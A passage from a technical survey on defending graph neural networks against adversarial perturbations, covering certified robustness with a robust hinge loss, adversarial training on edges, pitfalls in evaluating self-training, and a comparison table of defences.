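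For a node with class $y^*$, the quantity of interest is the smallest margin over another class $k$ that any permitted change can produce:

$$m(y^*,k)=\min_{\tilde X}\ \big[f_\theta(\tilde X,A)_{y^*}-f_\theta(\tilde X,A)_k\big].$$

If this is positive for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Computing it exactly is too hard, so Zügner and Günnemann compute a lower bound. They let the words take fractional values and loosen the network's non-linear function. For example, if a unit's input can lie between −1 and 1, the original function returns 0 for an input of 0, but the loosened version allows any output between 0 and 0.5. These changes give the attacker more freedom than a real one has, so a prediction that holds under them is certainly safe.

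The bound $\underline m_k$ has a gradient, so it can also go into the training loss. The robust hinge loss for a node is

$$\sum_{k\ne y^*}\max\{0,\ M-\underline m_k\}.$$

The loss is zero once the guaranteed margin over every other class reaches $M$. For labelled nodes, $M$ is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.20, which corresponds to a worst-case probability of 90%. A class adds 0.70 to the loss if the guaranteed margin over it is 1.5, and nothing if the margin is 3. A cross-entropy loss using the same bound would keep rewarding larger margins and so encourage overconfidence.

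The full method adds this term to the ordinary cross-entropy. It also applies the hinge to unlabelled nodes, using the model's prediction as the class and a smaller margin of about 0.41, or 60% confidence. The margin is smaller because the prediction may be wrong, so there is less reason to make the model confident in it.

The table compares ordinary cross-entropy training with this method. It shows the share of nodes with a certificate for $Q=12$ and the accuracy on unlabelled nodes.

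| Graph | Certified, cross-entropy | Certified, robust hinge loss | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, robust hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The missing certificates under cross-entropy reflect a real weakness. For about two thirds of the nodes in CiteSeer, Zügner and Günnemann found changes of up to 12 words that altered the prediction. Nodes in uniform neighbourhoods were the safest. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that withstood at least 50 changes had neighbourhoods in which the GCN assigned the same class to at least 80% of nodes.

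A certificate guarantees that a prediction won't change, not that it is right. On Cora-ML, 91% of nodes have certificates, but the model classifies only about 85% of all nodes correctly, including the labelled ones, so at least 6% of nodes have certificates for wrong predictions. The paper's claim that an attack with 12 changes "cannot do any harm" is also too strong, since a quarter of CiteSeer's nodes still have no certificate.

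Computing the bound takes about as much computation as running the network once for each class on the part of the graph around the node. Training for larger attacks lowers accuracy slightly. On CiteSeer, raising $Q$ from 12 to 48 lowered test accuracy from 68% to 66%.

GraphAT also trains against feature changes, but at each step it uses one approximation of the worst change, so a worse one may exist, whereas the hinge loss can rule that out within its budget. Neither method covers changes to edges.

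### Adversarial training on edges

The same idea carries over to edges in principle. Training looks for the weights that do best on the worst graph within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(A',X),y\big),$$

where $\Phi(A)$ contains all graphs that the attacker can reach from $A$. In practice an attack such as PGD finds a harmful graph, the model takes a training step on it, and the two alternate.

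In 2020, Geisler and colleagues wrote that adversarial training did not seem to improve robustness against changes to the graph structure. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study and called it an unsolved question. They argue that the gains in earlier work came from additional tricks such as self-training, in which a model's predictions for unlabelled nodes become extra training labels.

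In You and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but it included provisional labels for the unlabelled nodes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of those labels from the effect of the adversarial training itself.

Self-training is a particular problem because of how evasion tests usually work. The model trains on the whole clean graph, including the test nodes but not their labels, and the attacker changes edges afterwards. A defender could store the model's predictions for the clean graph and repeat them after the attack. This would lose no accuracy at any attack budget, but it would be useless for a node that arrived later. Self-training does a weaker version of this, because it trains the model to reproduce its clean predictions for the nodes that the attacker will target.

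A fairer test would keep the test nodes out of the graph until training is over, so that the model could not memorise answers for them. The same precaution makes sense for any defence that trains on its own predictions for unlabelled nodes, at least when the attack comes after training.

Adversarial training faces a different objection under poisoning, because the defender no longer has the clean graph and has to train on perturbations of the poisoned one. This teaches the model to give stable predictions around a graph that is already corrupted, which Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect could even strengthen the attack. Testing this properly would take a great deal of computation, because an adaptive poisoning attack has to differentiate through the whole training run, and adversarial training generates many attacks during that run.

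### The defences side by side

The table lists the main defences. The fourth column compares each defence with a GCN trained with cross-entropy, under the attack in the same row. The rows use different attacks, budgets and data splits, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

| Defence | What it relies on | Strongest attack tested | Result against the GCN | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Linked nodes share features | Adaptive, edges | No better | One pass over the edges |
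| GNNGuard | Linked nodes have similar representations | Adaptive, edges | No better | New edge weights in every layer |
| Pro-GNN | Similar features, few patterns of links | Adaptive, edges | About level | A number for every pair of nodes |
| SimP-GCN | A graph of similar nodes | Metattack, transfer | Better | Building the second graph |
| SP-AGCL | A graph of similar nodes, adversarial views | Metattack, transfer | Better on Cora and CiteSeer, worse on PubMed at 25% | Attacks during training |
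| Joint-cluster loss | Labels and averages of METIS clusters | Metattack, transfer | Better, usually by a few points | Small on small graphs |
| Soft-Median-GDC | A majority of genuine neighbours | Adaptive, edges | Better in some settings | Diffusion and new weights in every layer |
| RUNG | Genuine neighbours that are numerous and close | Adaptive, edges | Better, according to its own paper | Repeated reweighting |
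| Robust hinge loss | A bound on the effect of false features | Any feature change within the budget | Many more certified nodes | About one run of the network per class |
| Adversarial training on edges | Attacks seen in training | Nettack | Better, but with self-training | Attacks during training |

Several of these methods could work together, because they change different parts of the model. The joint-cluster loss works with any encoder, so it could train a GNN that uses the soft median. The soft median would then limit how much false edges affect a node's representation and its cluster's average. It is unclear whether the two gains would add up, since both may come from the same nodes, those with only a few false neighbours.
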